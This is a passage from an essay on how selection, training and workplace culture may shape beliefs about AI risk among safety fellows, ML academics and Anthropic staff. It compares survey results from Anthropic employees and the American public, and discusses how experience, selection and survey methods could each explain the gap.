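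MATS scored applicants partly on how closely they matched a reference ranking of AI risks, so it is unsurprising that its fellows rank those risks alike, and outsiders have a reason to put less weight on their agreement. But the formula applies to someone who knows only what the graduates believe. If a fellow publishes an experiment or an argument, outsiders can check it, and the fellow's admission score has no bearing on whether it is correct.

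Graduates themselves are in a more awkward position, because although they can go back over their reasons, the training may also have changed what seems to them like a good reason. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen recalls that graduate students at Oxford in his day mostly accepted a distinction between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is, while students at Harvard mostly rejected it. Both groups could read the same arguments, and Cohen thought he would probably have rejected the distinction if he had studied at Harvard. Rereading the arguments may not have helped him much, because he would have judged them as somebody trained at Oxford.

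White doubts that learning about such a history should weaken a belief as much as people tend to assume. Cohen already knew that able philosophers at Harvard disagreed with him. That should perhaps have made him less confident, but learning that each side had picked up its view at school may give him little further reason for doubt. Someone who has taken an AI safety course may therefore learn more from what capable people who reject the case for worrying about AI say about the same evidence than from tracing the origins of their own worry. The history matters more if it shows that the course left out the best objections, because the participant has then formed an opinion on only part of the evidence.

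Losing a reason for a belief is also different from gaining a reason to reject it. Someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and then realize that they got the number from their housemates. They should then go back to whatever the rest of their evidence supports, rather than to zero. That could be 5 percent, 20 percent again, or higher.

### Machine learning trains its own people

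The same standard applies to people who think the danger is small. Machine learning degrees attract students who like building AI and reward them for making it work better. According to Krueger in Transformer, most academics until quite recently considered concern about existential risk "very fringe". A doctoral student in one of their departments had good reason to keep such worries private. If a fellow's agreement with a mentor is weak evidence of danger, agreement among unworried professors was also fairly weak evidence of safety.

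AI companies also give their staff reasons to adjust. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. Researchers who expected trouble might not start a project. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. These former employees may have left unhappy, but their accounts describe something like a hidden curriculum.

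Companies also select people by outlook, though they don't all favor the same one. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The company has since grown to more than 5,000 people, and former employees told Nolan that it has sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. This growth offers a way to separate the effects of selection from those of socialization. If colleagues strongly influence one another, recent recruits who arrived without much concern about AI should become more like the early staff. If the culture depended mainly on whom the company hired, it should weaken as newcomers outnumber the early staff, whatever the company tells them.

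In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center discussed large surveys in which American adults were increasingly apprehensive about AI and AI experts were much more optimistic. The experts may be less afraid because they know more, or because people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to go into the field and then spend their careers among others who feel the same. If selection and social pressure explain safety researchers' worries, they might also explain the experts' optimism.

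### Anthropic's staff and the American public

A survey from August 2026 shows how little one can learn from a gap between two groups. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) asked American adults and Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. The table gives some of the differences. The growth figures come from entering each person's answers into an economic model.

| Measure | US adults | Anthropic staff |
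|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Say that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 that their answers imply (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

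A critic could easily attribute the 52-point gap on Nobel-level discoveries to working among colleagues who expect rapid progress. The gap could also come from selection, since people who expect rapid progress have more reason to join an AI company than people who doubt such progress.

Daily experience is another possible explanation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. It also tracked individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Employees who have watched this happen in their own jobs have evidence that most of the public lacks. Their work may also be easier to automate than most people's. A nurse and a programmer who agreed about what AI will be able to do could still give very different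 answers about their own working hours.

Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary of the survey, explains why Sacher and colleagues favor experience as the reason the two groups' forecasts differ. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Different theories of the labor market therefore don't seem to explain the different forecasts. This doesn't show that experience caused them, because selection or the influence of colleagues could have produced the same pattern.

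The two groups also held similar views of what AI could already do. If staff simply knew the technology better, one would expect the groups to disagree about the present too. Perhaps staff have seen more clearly how fast the tools improve.

Part of the gap may come from how the two surveys were run. Park reports that 10,980 adults answered through an online panel and that their answers were weighted to match the population. The 1,334 staff answered an unweighted internal poll. Going by Nolan's figure for the size of the company, most employees probably didn't respond, and those who did may have been the most enthusiastic. The public could also answer "don't know", and those answers were excluded, whereas staff could only skip a question. None of this seems likely to account for a 52-point gap. Staff also had a financial interest in the company's success, which might have made them readier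 to believe in rapid progress.

Separating these causes would require different data. Anthropic could ask new employees the same questions on their first day and a year later, and also ask people who turned down a job offer at about the same time. It could also compare departments, since a recruiter who rarely uses agents hears the same lunchtime conversation as an engineer who uses them all day. If only the engineers' forecasts rose, experience with agents would be the better explanation.

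Public expectations can also move quickly without any training. When the polling company Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 percent. Coxon's resignation and other AI news came between the two surveys, and it is hard to say how much any one event contributed. No other answer moved as much, and the growth implied by the median person's answers rose only from 5.4 to 5.6 percent. Still, a five-point rise in about a month is larger than the three-point rise in agreement that Kestin and Soares found among people who had just heard a talk about AI risk.
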